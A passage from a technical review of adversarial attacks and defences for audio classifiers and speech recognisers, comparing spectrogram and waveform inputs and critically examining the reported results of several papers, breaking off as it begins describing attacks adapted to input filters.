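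Not every front end uses a logarithm. Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, replaced it with per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which divides the energy in each band by a running average of its recent energy. *EdgeSpot* (2026), which describes a small keyword-spotting model, gives a formula equivalent to

PCEN(t, b) = (E(t, b) / (c + M(t, b))^a + d)^r − d^r

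where E is the mel energy, M is its running average, c is a tiny constant, and a, d and r are settings that the model can learn. Suppose that the energy in a band drops from 1 to 10⁻⁶ for a single frame. M is still close to 1, so adding 10⁻⁶ to that frame has almost no effect, whereas it would raise a logarithm by 0.69. In a long quiet stretch M falls too, and small additions matter again. Wang and colleagues designed PCEN to cope with speakers at different distances, and its effect on deliberate attacks is a separate question. Since the formula is differentiable, an attacker can follow the gradient through it.

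### The axes of a spectrogram

Image networks are built around the fact that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph and whatever its size. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds for a spectrogram only along its time axis. Moving a pattern later delays the sound, but moving it far up the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound. Enlarging the pattern stretches both its duration and its frequency range, which may also change what the sound is.

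*Multiscale Hierarchical Convolutional Networks* (2017) notes that shifting a wavelet spectrogram along its logarithmic frequency axis matches a real change of pitch for a pure sine wave, but that for more general signals no waveform would produce the shifted version. *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) concludes that networks cannot process spectrograms with a linear frequency axis the way they process images, and suggests using each frequency as a separate channel, like the red, green and blue of a photograph.

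Neighbouring cells in a spectrogram are also related differently from neighbouring pixels in an image. McLoughlin and colleagues compare adjacent frames to successive frames of a video rather than to adjacent points in a picture. A filter that smooths a spectrogram equally in both directions, as an image filter would, therefore blurs together two different kinds of change, over time and across frequency.

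The way a spectrogram is converted to pixel values also matters. Many researchers colour their spectrograms because image networks expect three channels. McLoughlin and colleagues see no logical justification for this, since the colours depend on the plotting software and even on its version. The decibel range matters even in greyscale. If a spectrogram maps the range from −100 to 0 decibels onto pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a change of 3.1 decibels in every cell, enough to double or halve its energy. If the range starts at −80 decibels, the same budget allows only 2.5 decibels.

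### Attacking the waveform

Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, compared waveform and spectrogram models on equal terms by applying every perturbation to the waveform. They attacked five networks trained on FSDKaggle2018, a collection of everyday sounds in 41 classes. Four networks used log-mel spectrograms and one used raw samples. The raw-sample network and one of the log-mel networks were both DenseNets and differed mainly in their input. Their clean accuracies were fairly close, at 86.1% and 89.9% respectively.

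The test set held 246 recordings, six from each class. Besides FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack, Subramanian and colleagues used DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest change of label. At an SNR of 20 decibels, FGSM succeeded only 31% of the time on average, not much better than white noise at 21%. The two stronger attacks nearly always succeeded, so the size of the perturbation they needed is a more useful measure than their success rate.

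| DenseNet input | Clean accuracy | SNR, DeepFool | SNR, Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mel spectrogram | 89.9% | 55.4 dB | 55.7 dB |
| Waveform | 86.1% | 41.8 dB | 45.6 dB |

DeepFool's perturbations had to be nearly five times as large in amplitude to fool the waveform network, and Carlini and Wagner's about three times. Attacks on the other log-mel networks had SNRs of 49 to 53 decibels, so the waveform network also differed from log-mel networks with other architectures. Subramanian and colleagues suggested that raw audio models might be more robust. The logarithm's magnifying effect would help explain this. In one example, Carlini and Wagner's attack added noise to the silence at the end of a glockenspiel recording.

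The evidence is thin, because it includes only one waveform network, and perturbations below 1% of the recording's amplitude fooled even that one. Some of the numbers also look wrong. The paper reports an average of 41.81 decibels for DeepFool over all five networks, which is exactly the waveform network's own figure, although the other four were all above 49. The perturbations from its targeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack have average SNRs of 93 to 109 decibels, so quiet that rounding to 16 bits would swamp many of them. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its exact size.

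Subramanian and colleagues also tested each network's adversarial examples on the other four, and at most 10% transferred. Of 492 examples made on the log-mel DenseNet, only one fooled the waveform version of that network, and no examples from the other three networks fooled it. However, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack stop close to the point where the label first changes, and such small perturbations often fail on a different model, so these results don't show that waveform models are safe from adversarial examples made on other models.

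### Attacking a picture of the sound

*From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020) compared three representations of environmental sounds: an ordinary Fourier spectrogram, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) and a wavelet spectrogram. MFCCs summarise the shape of each log-mel frame in a few numbers, here 13 to 40. A wavelet spectrogram is made by comparing the sound with stretched and shifted copies of a short wave. A longer version of the paper, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), added mel spectrograms.

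They turned each spectrogram into an 8-bit colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and trained ResNet-18, an image network, on each kind separately. They then ran six attacks, all of which perturbed the images and were therefore feature-space attacks. For each attack they reported the number of gradient computations it needed and a fooling score, which is near 1 when the attack nearly always succeeds. The table shows their results on UrbanSound8k, a set of 8,732 city sounds, at the settings with the best clean accuracy. The transfer ratio is the average share of adversarial examples made for one of three networks (ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet) that also fooled another of the three.

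| Representation | Clean accuracy | Fooling score, FGSM | Fooling score, Carlini and Wagner | Gradient computations, Carlini and Wagner | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 71.3% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 2,791 | 0.60 |
| Fourier | 92.2% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 3,342 | 0.67 |
| Mel | 90.2% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 3,521 | not reported |
| Wavelet | 94.7% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 4,684 | 0.71 |

Esmaeilpour and colleagues recommend wavelets for their accuracy and the extra computation needed to attack them, and MFCCs for their low transfer ratio. Neither recommendation is based much on robustness in the usual sense. A defender gains little by making one attack take 4,684 steps instead of 2,791 when FGSM, which takes a single step, succeeds nearly as often or more often. FGSM also had no fixed upper limit on its perturbation, so a fooling score near 1 is unsurprising. As for transfer, the MFCC network misclassified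 29% of unaltered sounds, and its clean accuracy was 21 points below that of the Fourier network. With such a large gap in accuracy, any difference in robustness is hard to attribute to the representation alone.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues also report an inverse relation between accuracy and robustness. This holds in some comparisons between settings of one representation, but their table shows the opposite between representations, where the wavelet network was the most accurate and had the lowest fooling score under FGSM.

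A more revealing side experiment in the longer paper changed the colouring of the spectrograms but not the sounds. Different colour maps made no noticeable difference, but switching the images from the usual RGB to a scheme based on hue, saturation and brightness lowered the average fooling score for Fourier spectrograms to 0.75 and clean accuracy to 71.9% on UrbanSound8k. An attack on a colour image can also alter red, green and blue independently, and most combinations of the three are missing from the colour map. A pixel with a missing combination represents no energy value, so the image may not decode to a spectrogram, let alone a sound.

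Esmaeilpour and colleagues justify attacking images by describing a spectrogram and its signal as "bijectively convertible", meaning that each determines the other exactly. This does not hold when the phase is discarded or for the inconsistent spectrograms that Marafioti and colleagues describe, and the 2020 paper itself calls the conversion lossy. The results apply to an attacker who can insert an image between the front end and the network. Researchers still run attacks at this point. For instance, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) applies PGD to spectrograms. This is reasonable for studying the network, but applying the results to recordings requires a further test.

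### From an edited spectrogram back to sound

*Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test on GTZAN, a set of 1,000 thirty-second music clips in ten genres. They cut each clip into overlapping five-second segments, classified every segment, and combined the predictions. One network took spectrograms as input and another took the waveform.

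Koerich and colleagues report that BIM attacks on mel spectrograms cut the spectrogram network's accuracy from 81.87% to 12.09%, close to the 10% that guessing would give. In a separate experiment, they attacked Fourier spectrograms with FGSM and rebuilt audio from them, and the waveform network's accuracy on that audio fell from 78.29% to 27.91%. They could not test audio rebuilt from the mel spectrograms because Griffin-Lim made even unattacked music too noisy, with an SNR of only 8.7 decibels, so the mel attack was shown to work only in feature space.

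For the Fourier spectrograms, Koerich and colleagues combined the attacked magnitudes with the original phase. Without an attack, this method reproduced the music almost perfectly.

| Attack on the Fourier spectrogram | Accuracy, spectrogram network | Accuracy, waveform network on rebuilt audio | SNR of rebuilt audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 78.3% | above 90 dB |
| FGSM | 16.8% | 27.9% | 14.6 dB |
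| BIM | 9.9% | 33.4% | 20.2 dB |

The two networks had similar clean accuracy, which makes this part of the comparison fairer. BIM did more damage to the spectrogram network but less to the waveform network. Its perturbation may have been overfitted to the network it attacked, but a simpler explanation is that the perturbation was quieter.

Both perturbations were loud, at roughly 19% and 10% of the music's amplitude. Four listeners compared original and attacked clips and on average noticed a difference in every pair, usually a slight background noise. Ordinary noise at that level can also change a classifier's answer. Subramanian and colleagues found that white noise at 20 decibels changed 21% of the labels, although they used other networks and sounds. Koerich and colleagues did not test random noise of the same loudness, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 27.9% comes from the adversarial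 pattern. They also did not pass the rebuilt audio through the spectrogram network again, which would have shown how much of the original attack survived the conversion.

Other attacks choose the perturbation in feature space but ensure the result is a real sound. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen did this for music genres in 2015. According to Subramanian and colleagues, they attacked log-mel spectrograms while keeping them convertible to audio with Griffin-Lim. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to speech recognition. It produces the attacked recording with a vocoder, which generates speech from features, and the recogniser then computes its own features from that recording. The recogniser's word error rate was 78.23% even when smartphones recorded the attacked speech from a loudspeaker. The experiment also included a control that Koerich and colleagues lacked, in which the vocoder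 generated speech with the attack objective switched off. The error rate was then only 6.6%, close to that of clean speech, so the vocoder itself added few errors.

### Deepfake detectors in 2025

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested twelve detectors of synthetic speech on five datasets, six that take waveforms as input and six that take spectrograms. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector below that ranks the two in the wrong order more often than not.

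| Attack | Average AUC, waveform detectors | Average AUC, spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Spectrogram detectors look much more robust under PGD but clearly less robust under Carlini and Wagner's attack or DeepFool. They also had a higher AUC before the attacks, and the twelve detectors differ in architecture as well as input, so comparing averages would not isolate the effect of the spectrogram even if every number were correct.

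The spectrogram results have more serious problems. Uddin and colleagues define the attacks on the input audio but do not explain how the gradient passes back through the spectrogram step. PGD did barely any better than FGSM against the spectrogram detectors, although it had far more effect on the waveform detectors. On the ASVspoof 2024 dataset, each spectrogram detector had exactly the same AUC under all four attacks, which is very unlikely if four different algorithms ran. The sixth detector, CQTNet, had an AUC equal to the average of the other five, to two decimal places, on every dataset and under every attack.

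Some entries are even mathematically impossible. Under FGSM, the benchmark reports an AUC of 0.52 and an equal error rate of 24% for one detector on the same data. That error rate means that, at some threshold, the detector catches 76% of the fakes and accepts 76% of the genuine recordings, so its AUC must be at least 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58. Until someone reruns these experiments, we cannot use the spectrogram half of the benchmark to tell which kind of input is more robust.

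### Filters instead of noise

All of these attacks add a separate change to each sample or pixel. Microphones and rooms instead strengthen some frequencies and weaken others throughout a recording. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, a 2026 conference paper by Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, turns this effect into an attack. The attack multiplies each mel band by a gain h that stays constant over time and lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At each step, the paper's version of PGD sums the gradient over all the frames in a band and moves that band's gain in the harmful direction.

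The attacker therefore controls only one number per band, 64 or 128 depending on the network, instead of thousands. If the gain acts on the energy before the logarithm, as a real filter would, it adds log h to every frame of the band. With ε = 0.3, the logarithm can fall by up to 0.36 or rise by up to 0.26. An ordinary pixel budget large enough to allow these changes would also let the attacker change every cell independently, which is a far more powerful attack that no microphone could produce.

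A noise budget is no better a guide to what listeners hear. Raising the energy in every band by 30% makes a recording only 1.1 decibels louder, which a listener would hardly notice. As a perturbation of the waveform, however, the change has a signal-to-noise ratio of 17 decibels, so it counts as louder than the audible noise that the BIM attack added in the experiment by Koerich and colleagues.

Dettmer and colleagues attacked two widely used networks, PaSST and CNN14, on ESC-50, Speech Commands and NSynth, a collection of about 306,000 musical notes. They trained five copies of each network on each dataset. Accuracy fell markedly even at small values of ε, although the training data included random changes in loudness and other distortions. The attack beat a random search for harmful gains in every case except CNN14 on NSynth, where the difference was not statistically significant.

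The attack is probably weaker than it could be. At ε = 1 the attacker can silence the recording by setting every gain to zero, yet the search did not reliably find this solution. Its update also treats all frames in a band alike, whereas the exact gradient would give louder frames more weight. The measured accuracies are therefore upper bounds on the robust accuracy, which may be much lower.

Adversarial training against the filters helped on all three datasets, even with a small ε, but it slightly lowered clean accuracy and made training take up to ten times as long. Dettmer and colleagues tested these PaSST networks with the same attack they had used in training, so it is unclear how well the networks would withstand a stronger search or ordinary noise.

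Dettmer and colleagues applied the gains to the mel spectrogram, so this too was a feature-space attack, although a smooth set of gains is much easier to reproduce in sound than arbitrary edits to single cells. They believed they were the first to study such filters, but *Malafide* (2023) had already described a similar attack on detectors of fake speech. That attack applies an optimised filter to the recording itself, so the result is always a playable sound. The filter has far fewer coefficients than the recording has samples, and the attacker can prepare it in advance and reuse it on different utterances and speakers.

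## Image defences reported to work on spoken commands

Some image defences make sound classifiers harder to attack. Spoken-command networks trained with gradient regularisation or Defensive Tensorization withstood attacks that defeated an ordinary network. Adversarial training has similarly helped classifiers of environmental sounds. However, most of the audio tests used weak attacks or attacked something other than the sound, so the scores are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear.

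### Penalising steep gradients

Most attacks follow a gradient, so one way to hinder them is to train a network whose gradients are small. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, did this with an extra penalty during training. A classifier gives every label a score Z and answers with the highest. If t is the correct label, the gap

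R(x) = max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x) − Zₜ(x)

is negative when the answer is right, and the attacker wants to push it above zero. Yu and colleagues trained the network to minimise

cross-entropy loss + c · ‖∇ₓ R(x)‖

where c sets the strength of the penalty. To a first approximation, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise R by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, so a small gradient leaves little to exploit. The method needs no adversarial examples, which makes it cheap. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 training steps took 12 minutes, against more than 76 for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

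The approximation holds only close to the original input. A network's output can change slowly there and sharply a short distance away, and an attack that takes many steps may reach the steeper region. Yu and colleagues also cite gradients five times smaller as proof of robustness, but halving every score would halve the gradients without changing any of the network's answers.

The tests of the defence used FGSM, BIM, and a similar iterative attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's penalty as its loss. The speech network had three layers and sorted Speech Commands clips into twelve classes.

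| Dataset and budget | Undefended, BIM | Defended, FGSM | Defended, BIM | Defended, Carlini and Wagner's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 22.5% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0% | 28.2% | 5.9% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 brightness levels | 0.1% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 brightness levels | 0.0% | 26.2% | 17.0% | 17.3% |
| Speech Commands, 0.25 | 11.5% | 55.2% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
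| Speech Commands, 0.5 | 0.1% | 31.7% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| Speech Commands, 0.75 | 0.0% | 16.5% | 8.9% | 9.3% |

At the smallest speech budget, the defence raised accuracy under BIM from 11.5% to 48.6% and lowered clean accuracy only from 87.0% to 84.6%. Results were similar on all three datasets, with the defence helping clearly at small budgets but little at large ones. There is no sign here that the method loses its effect on audio, but it was a modest defence even on images. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 5.9% under a ten-step attack, while adversarial training kept 89.3% under a far stronger attack.

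The speech budgets are hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues added the perturbations to the MFCCs (40 numbers per frame) rather than to the sound, reasoning that the MFCCs were the network's direct input. Some edits in this feature-space attack may therefore match no sound. If the 40 numbers came from 40 mel bands by a length-preserving transform with natural logarithms, changing each number by 0.25 would change the energy in a typical band by roughly a quarter. Even a faint hiss can change it by more than that during a pause.

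The settings that Yu and colleagues give for the iterative attacks on speech also cannot be the ones used for the table. They list 8 steps of 0.002, which can move a feature by at most 0.016. All three budgets are far larger than this, so accuracy under BIM would have been the same at each, but it was 48.6%, 16.8% and 8.9%.

The lowest speech scores also look odd. The undefended network fell to 0.0%, but the regularised one levelled off near 9%. With an older version of the penalty, which Yu and colleagues also tested, accuracy stayed between 8.4% and 8.7% under every attack at the two larger budgets. With twelve equally common labels, a network that always gives the same answer is right 8.3% of the time. Perhaps these networks gave one label to nearly every attacked clip, and the attacks had too little gradient to change that label on the clips where it was correct. If so, a stronger attack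 could reduce accuracy to zero.

### Randomising the weights

Bulat, Kossaifi and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive Tensorization*, tried to make the network itself a moving target. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional table W, indexed by output channel, input channel, height and width. A Tucker decomposition writes this table as a core table G multiplied along each dimension by a matrix U:

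W = G ×₁ U₁ ×₂ U₂ ×₃ U₃ ×₄ U₄

Each time the network runs, the defence keeps each slice of the core with probability θ, deletes the others, and rebuilds the weights from what remains. The rebuilt weight table stays full and all the weights shift together, whereas ordinary dropout sets some values to zero. Bulat and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the network except the random draws.

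They ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and put a smaller one on Speech Commands in an appendix. The speech network took the raw waveform as input, with no spectrogram. These are the results for θ = 0.9:

| Test | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 95.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 | 22.5% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 0.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.4% |
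| Speech Commands, no attack | 93.8% | 88.1% |
| Speech Commands, FGSM at 0.008 | 33.0% | 61.0% |
| Speech Commands, FGSM at 0.032 | 14.9% | 44.2% |
| Speech Commands, FGSM at 0.063 | 7.6% | 35.7% |

At 0.008, the defence also raised the accuracy of a speech network with one-bit weights and activations from 12.2% to 56.0%. So the method works with a waveform network in the sense that the network resists FGSM much better and still learns the task, though its clean accuracy drops by about six points.

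The speech experiment used only FGSM, a one-step attack that can make a network look more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, switching from FGSM to a ten-step PGD attack cut the defended network's accuracy by 42 points. A similar drop would leave little of the defended speech network's 44.2% or 35.7% accuracy. The undefended speech network kept 33.0% accuracy at a budget that is far from quiet, as the next calculation shows, which suggests that FGSM was too weak even against a network with no defence.

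Randomness makes a one-step test even less informative. Bulat and colleagues explain that the loss changes on every pass, so it is hard for an attack to converge on a fixed perturbation, which is close to a description of obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack, normally the stronger test, left the defended CIFAR-10 network with higher accuracy than plain PGD did, which also suggests that the randomness was interfering with the attack. On images, Bulat and colleagues ran an adaptive attack with 500 steps and gradients averaged over up to 20 random draws. Their best model, presumably the one that also had adversarial training, kept 54.9% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 75.4% under ordinary PGD. The defence therefore has some support on images, but nobody has reported the same attack on the speech network.

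### What an image budget sounds like

Bulat and colleagues converted their speech budgets from image budgets. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 and waveform samples from −1 to 1, a range 2 units wide, so a budget of 8 brightness levels becomes 8/255 × 2, or about 0.063. The two smaller budgets correspond to about 1 and 4 levels.

The conversion keeps the perturbation at the same fraction of the available range, but speech uses that range very differently from a photograph. Suppose that a recording has a root-mean-square level r. FGSM changes practically every one of its n samples by exactly ε, so the recording has an ℓ2 norm of r√n and the perturbation one of ε√n. The lengths cancel:

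SNR = 20 · log₁₀(r/ε)

For speech at a plausible level of 0.05, a budget of 0.063 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 · log₁₀(0.05/0.063), or about −2 decibels, which means the noise is louder than the speech.

| Budget | Brightness levels | SNR, quiet speech (r = 0.02) | SNR, r = 0.05 | SNR, loud speech (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 1 | 8 dB | 16 dB | 22 dB |
| 0.032 | 4 | −4 dB | 4 dB | 10 dB |
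| 0.063 | 8 | −10 dB | −2 dB | 4 dB |

By the same formula, changing a photograph by 8 levels gives an SNR of 24 decibels if its root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5. Pixel values spread over most of their range, whereas audio samples cluster around zero, especially in pauses. Where the speech drops to 0.001, a perturbation of 0.063 is 36 decibels louder than the speech.

Even the smallest of these budgets, 0.008, is large. Subramanian and colleagues fooled undefended sound classifiers at signal-to-noise ratios above 40 decibels, which for speech at a level of 0.05 means a budget of about 0.0005, one-sixteenth as large. At the largest budget, where the ratio is −2 decibels, the 35.7% accuracy reflects the network's tolerance of loud noise as much as its resistance to adversarial examples. Bulat and colleagues did not report accuracy under random noise of the same level, which would have separated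 the two. Their experiment thus combines a weak attack, which makes the defence look stronger than it is, with budgets so large that no defence could be expected to do well.

### Adversarial training on spectrograms

Adversarial training has the best record on images, and Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal tested it on sound in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020). They used environmental recordings from ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K, not spoken commands, and ran no image experiments. They trained six image networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and three ResNets, on Fourier and wavelet spectrograms, with and without extra features that describe harmony. To save time, they made the adversarial training examples with FGSM instead of PGD, which Mądry and colleagues had used.

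They tested every network against six attacks, a broader range than they used in training. These included DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, two versions of BIM, and an attack that only queries the network. All six altered the spectrogram rather than the recording.

With the perturbation limited to an ℓ2 norm of 3, the attacks fooled the adversarially trained networks between 49% and 59% of the time on average. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues appear to have chosen that limit because attacks within it fooled the undefended networks more than 90% of the time. Without the limit, the attacks also fooled the trained networks more than 90% of the time, but they needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before. That ratio is the most useful result, since any network can be fooled by a large enough perturbation.

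Defending the networks lowered their clean accuracy by 7 to 29 points. GoogLeNet on the Fourier spectrograms of ESC-50 lost the least, falling from 67.8% to about 60.9%. The attacks fooled it 53% of the time, so if that rate refers to sounds it had classified correctly, its accuracy under attack was around 29%. That figure is an average over six attacks, and a real attacker could lower it by picking the one that works best on each sound.

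The ℓ2 limit of 3 is also smaller than it looks, because it covers the whole input, and these spectrograms had 1,568 by 768 cells, or about 1.2 million. A perturbation of length 3, spread evenly, changes each cell by 0.0027, which is less than one 8-bit brightness level if the cells run from 0 to 1. The same norm would allow about twenty times as much change per value, 0.054, on a CIFAR-10 picture.

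Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on clean recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, two normally trained networks had average precision scores of 0.49 and 0.47 on clean validation recordings, and adversarial training with a well-chosen budget raised both. Adversarial training can also use attacks other than FGSM. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) describes a pronunciation classifier trained on PGD examples. Its accuracy fell modestly as the attack grew stronger, while the accuracy of a normally trained version fell quickly. Both training and testing used PGD, so other attacks might reduce its accuracy more.

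### One defence on both images and sounds

Few studies test the same defence on both images and audio, but three recent papers do. The method that appears to carry over best comes from *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026). Once a detector has flagged an input as adversarial, the defender attacks the input again until its label changes, and takes the new label as the true one.

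Morimoto and colleagues' method recovered the correct label for 91% to 100% of adversarial examples on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for 97.9% to 100% on ten spoken commands. It works because most attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the example just across the boundary from its original class. An attacker who knows this can move the example further past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the method recovered only 12% when FGSM aimed for the network's fifth most likely label and moved the image much further. Morimoto and colleagues did not try targeted attacks on speech, or any attack designed to defeat the method, so the high speech scores come from the kind of attack that suits it.

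The other two studies defend encoders that map pictures, sounds and other inputs to points in one shared space, where the nearest class description gives the label. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, left such an encoder unchanged and trained a small network on top of it with adversarial examples made in advance. In one version, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.3% to 4.7% on ImageNet at 8/255 and from 1.5% to 48.3% on ESC-50, so the defence appeared to work far better on sound.

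The ESC-50 figure cannot be a real robust accuracy. The defended model scored 40.1% on clean sounds, 35.4% at 2/255, 45.6% at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can use any perturbation that fits within 2/255, so robust accuracy at 8/255 can be at most 35.4%. The scores may rise with the budget because the added network learned to recognise traces of its training attack, which ran at 8/255, and the test examples carried the same traces because the attack did not account for that network. Liao and colleagues also trained on all 2,000 clips of ESC-50, which would include the ones they tested on. The ImageNet scores fall as the budget grows, as expected.

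*RLBind* (Lu, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. Lu retrained the LanguageBind encoder in two stages. The first brings the embeddings of a clean input and its attacked copy closer together, and the second trains them to have the same similarity to each class description. The attack was APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table shows accuracy before and after the defence for the version with the larger training budget.

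| Attack budget | ImageNet photographs | ESC-50 sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% to 77.4% | 94.8% to 92.5% |
| 2/255 | 9.1% to 51.6% | 19.5% to 34.3% |
| 4/255 | 2.8% to 33.0% | 14.3% to 18.0% |

At 4/255 the defence gained 30 points on photographs and under 4 on sounds. The gain on sounds amounts to 15 of the 400 test clips, which is too small to measure reliably, so it is uncertain whether the defence mostly fails on audio. Liao and colleagues attacked the same undefended encoder on ESC-50 with AutoAttack and got 4.1% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 14.3% under Lu's attack, a larger difference than the defence made on sounds.

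Lu also does not say whether the perturbation was added to the waveform or the spectrogram, so it is unclear how loud a change of 4/255 would be. The encoder trained on over a million photographs but only 1,600 sounds, with one pass through each set. Adversarial training needs a lot of data even on CIFAR-10, so the shortage of recordings could explain much of the difference. Repeating the image experiment with 1,600 photographs would show how much it explains.

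## Image-style filters and a speech-specific detector, tested twice

Few of the audio experiments so far used an attack designed for the defence under test. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) used such attacks in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, and asked whether lessons from image research carry over to sound. They tested four defences borrowed from image research, then proposed their own detector, which applies only to speech. Other researchers later broke the detector and reopened the question of whether the borrowed defences work on audio.

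### Three filters and an autoencoder

Yang and colleagues used 16-bit recordings, in which each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Their first filter, quantisation, rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of a chosen step size. A step size of 256 leaves 256 levels, as many as a greyscale photograph usually has. Local smoothing replaces each sample with the median or average of itself and its neighbours, three on each side in the main test. Downsampling halves the sampling rate to 8 kHz and then restores it by estimating the missing samples, which removes all sound above 4 kHz.

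The fourth defence copies MagNet, an image defence that Meng and Chen published in 2017. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Because the network has learned to rebuild only normal inputs, an adversarial perturbation should be lost in the rebuilding. Feeding in a whole recording at once did not work for speech, so Yang and colleagues had the autoencoder rebuild each recording frame by frame and then joined the rebuilt frames.

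The first test used adversarial examples made without any defence in place. One set attacked a classifier of ten spoken commands, using a genetic algorithm that improves perturbations by trial and error and needs no gradients. The algorithm could change each sample by at most 5. The other set came from CommanderSong, an attack that hides voice commands in pop songs, whose designers supplied 25 examples.

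| Defence | Commands: attacker's word recognised | Songs: hidden command recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| Downsampling | 3.2% | 8% |
| Quantisation (step 256) | 2.1% | 4% |
| Median smoothing | 2.7% | 4% |
| Autoencoder | 8.2% | not tested |

Quantisation also returned 63.8% of the attacked commands to their correct label and lowered clean accuracy only from 89.2% to 89.0%. But this attack was easy to stop. With a step of 256, a change of 5 pushes a sample over a rounding boundary only about 2% of the time, so rounding removes nearly all of the perturbation. An attacker who knew the step could find samples close to a boundary and change each by 5 or less, which would shift its rounded value by 256. A one-second clip would have about 600 such samples if their values were evenly spread. Yang and colleagues did not try this on the command classifier, since they ran their adaptive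 attacks only on speech recognition.

The autoencoder's 8.2% is weak evidence of a good defence, because destroying the recording completely would give a similar figure. Yang and colleagues point out that the classifier would then be guessing, and with ten labels a guess matches the attacker's target word about 10% of the time.

For speech recognition, they took 50 recordings each from LibriSpeech and Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read by volunteers, and attacked DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method. The table gives the word error rate against what the speaker actually said, so a good defence lowers it for attacked speech without raising it for clean speech.

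| Defence | Common Voice, clean | Common Voice, attacked | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 95.9% | 3.05% | 102.8% |
| Median smoothing | 27.0% | 73.6% | 3.6% | 35.1% |
| Downsampling | 31.2% | 69.6% | 11.8% | 41.2% |
| Quantisation (step 256) | 42.9% | 70.7% | 3.5% | 29.1% |
| Quantisation (step 1,024) | 62.4% | 70.0% | 30.7% | 36.6% |
| Autoencoder | 57.6% | 76.5% | 30.0% | 99.4% |

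The filters recovered much of the original speech on LibriSpeech but far less on Common Voice, where the recogniser performed poorly even on clean recordings. The rounding step did no harm on LibriSpeech but raised the error rate on clean Common Voice speech by 15 points, perhaps because many volunteers recorded themselves at a lower volume.

The autoencoder damaged clean speech more than any other defence except the coarsest rounding. It raised the error rate on clean recordings from 27.5% to 57.6% for Common Voice and from 3.05% to 30.0% for LibriSpeech. (Yang and colleagues compare the 30.0% with a baseline of 12.4%, but that baseline comes from a test without a language model, so 3.05% is the matching figure.) The autoencoder also left attacked LibriSpeech recordings almost as garbled as before.

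MagNet's failure is weak evidence that images and audio differ. Yang and colleagues took it as a sign of this because MagNet had done well on images against attackers who did not know about it. But an autoencoder that cannot reproduce ordinary speech will fail with or without an attack, and a better one might have done more. Later purifiers based on diffusion models and neural codecs rebuild speech far more faithfully. Adaptive attacks had also already beaten MagNet on images, so its success there was only partial.

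### Attacks designed for the filters

Yang and colleagues next assumed an attacker who knows which filter is in use. Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech minimises ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), where δ is the perturbation, t is the phrase the attacker wants, and ℓ measures how far the recogniser is from transcribing t. To get past quantisation, they made the perturbation a multiple of the rounding step:

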